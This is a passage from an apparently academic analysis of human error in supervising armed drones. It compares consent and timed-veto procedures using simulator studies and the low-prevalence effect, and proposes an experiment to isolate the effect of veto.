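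These figures may not apply directly to drones, for two reasons. First, a MAUVE operator didn't have to search for a cancellation, because it arrived as a red message with a sound. The search results fit ALOA's blurred tanks better. Second, the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead become more willing to report the rare category. Drone crews who learn late or never whether a strike was justified might therefore show a weaker effect than people in the laboratory.

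The cause of the misses also affects the choice between consent and veto. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. An operator whose mind has wandered may not respond, and a missing response leads to a wrongful strike only under veto. If the main cause is reluctance to object, as Caruso and colleagues' results suggest, the operator looks at the proposal and accepts it under either procedure. The rarity of bad proposals would then make both procedures more dangerous than the simulator results suggest, but might not widen the gap between them.

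### Participants, stakes and speed

Other features of the experiments also bias the measured error rates, some making them higher than they would be in service and others lower.

| Feature | In the main experiments | Probable effect on the rate of wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students in ALOA, mostly Air Force officers and trainees in MAUVE | Too high, though experience may also bring misplaced trust |
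| Training | About one to two hours for Lin's students and the MIT operators | Too high |
| Stakes | Nobody could be hurt | Too high, if people take real strikes more seriously |
| Scoring | A small penalty in MAUVE, and equal weight for both kinds of wrong answer in ALOA's accuracy scores | Too high, if the scoring influenced operators |
| Simulation speed | Aircraft about four times faster than real ones in MAUVE | Too high, because changes of plan come faster |
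| Mission length | Two hours at most | Too low, because boredom has less time to build up |
| Frequency of bad strikes | Roughly 10 to 40 percent | Too low |

More practice would probably prevent some errors, particularly those caused by confusion about the controls. Two of the 12 MIT operators needed an extra practice session to reach the minimum standard. But experience doesn't seem to prevent every error. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how rarity affected them, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that both airport security officers and radiologists show the effect. Olson and Sarter's experienced airline pilots also approved faulty plans. This evidence is indirect, because neither the ALOA experiments nor the MIT experiment compared students with serving drone operators on the same strike task.

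In MAUVE, a wrongful strike lost operators 45 points, the same as bringing one aircraft back to base 45 seconds late and less than taking five hits from enemy defences. Mitchell and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour and offered $50 to the best performer. The instructions ranked orders from intelligence above destroying targets, so operators had some reason to be careful, but a heavier penalty might still have changed their behaviour. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare items better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although frequency affected detection more than reward did. Operators who feared a penalty for wrongful strikes would probably also stop more valid ones.

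Radiologists reading mammograms missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real, so people supervising armed drones may not do much better with real lives at stake than they did in the laboratory.

The faster aircraft in MAUVE leave operators less time to repair a plan, so more operators may overlook a cancellation. But the higher speed also removes the long quiet periods in which attention fades. The 19 percent figure might therefore be too high for a busy half-hour and too low for the end of a dull shift.

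Both simulators also used simulated aircraft. The Patriot shootdowns during the Iraq war show that operators of a real weapon can fail to stop a wrong engagement, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many wrong engagements the operators prevented.

Comparisons between veto and consent are more reliable than absolute error rates when a bias affects both procedures equally. The extra workload from fast aircraft may not affect them equally, because an overlooked proposal becomes a strike only under veto. For the same reason, short missions probably exaggerate the performance of veto more than that of consent. Frequent bad strikes would have the same effect if they keep operators attentive.

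### An experiment that would isolate the veto

A decisive experiment would give two groups the same weapons task and change only what happens when the operator does not respond. Unlike in ALOA, every request would propose an attack, so the default would always matter.

| Variable | Settings |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Consent or timed veto, with each operator using only one |
| Window | 10, 20 or 40 seconds, identical under both procedures |
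| Vehicles | Four or eight, with the same total number of requests per minute |
| Invalid strikes | 2 percent of proposals, or 20 percent in a comparison group |

Crossing the procedures, windows and vehicle counts gives 12 combinations. By testing all of them, the experimenters could see whether a longer window helps more under veto than under consent, and whether that changes with eight vehicles. Keeping the number of requests constant would separate the effect of tracking more vehicles from the effect of making more decisions. A further condition could let requests rise with the number of vehicles, as they probably would on a mission.

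The experimenters should report wrongful strikes as a share of all invalid proposals and missed targets as a share of all valid ones, without combining the two into one score. They should apply the same rules to expired requests in both groups, which Lin's scoring of agreement did not do. They also need to record whether the operator opened each request.

Such an experiment has to be long because few proposed strikes are invalid. Detecting a rise in wrongful strikes from 10 to 20 percent of invalid proposals takes about 200 invalid proposals per procedure, which means 10,000 proposals in all for each procedure if 2 percent are invalid. With 40 people per group and one proposal a minute, each person would work for a little over four hours, preferably in several sessions, and see five invalid proposals. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need 56 people.

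That is enough to compare consent with veto averaged over the windows and vehicle counts. Comparing them with the same precision within each of the six combinations of window and vehicle count would take about six times as many people. If money is short, dropping the eight-vehicle condition would be better than making invalid strikes common, which was one of the main weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

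The comparison group needs only 1,000 proposals per procedure to include 200 invalid ones. It should see the same invalid proposals as the main group, just as the radiologists saw the same mammograms in both settings. The difference between the groups' detection rates would show how much detection improves when invalid proposals are frequent. The order and timing of the proposals should also vary between operators, so that a single awkward event can't dominate the results.

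Participants should include students and serving operators, divided evenly between consent and veto. The experimenters should tell them in advance how serious each kind of error is, and withhold results until the end of the mission if real crews wouldn't receive them sooner.

The method Evans and colleagues used could provide a further check. They suggested that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to audit performance. A military could similarly insert known invalid strikes into its regular simulator exercises without telling the crews which they were. Six a week across all crews would give about 300 a year, and invalid strikes would still be rare if the crews handled several hundred proposals a week.
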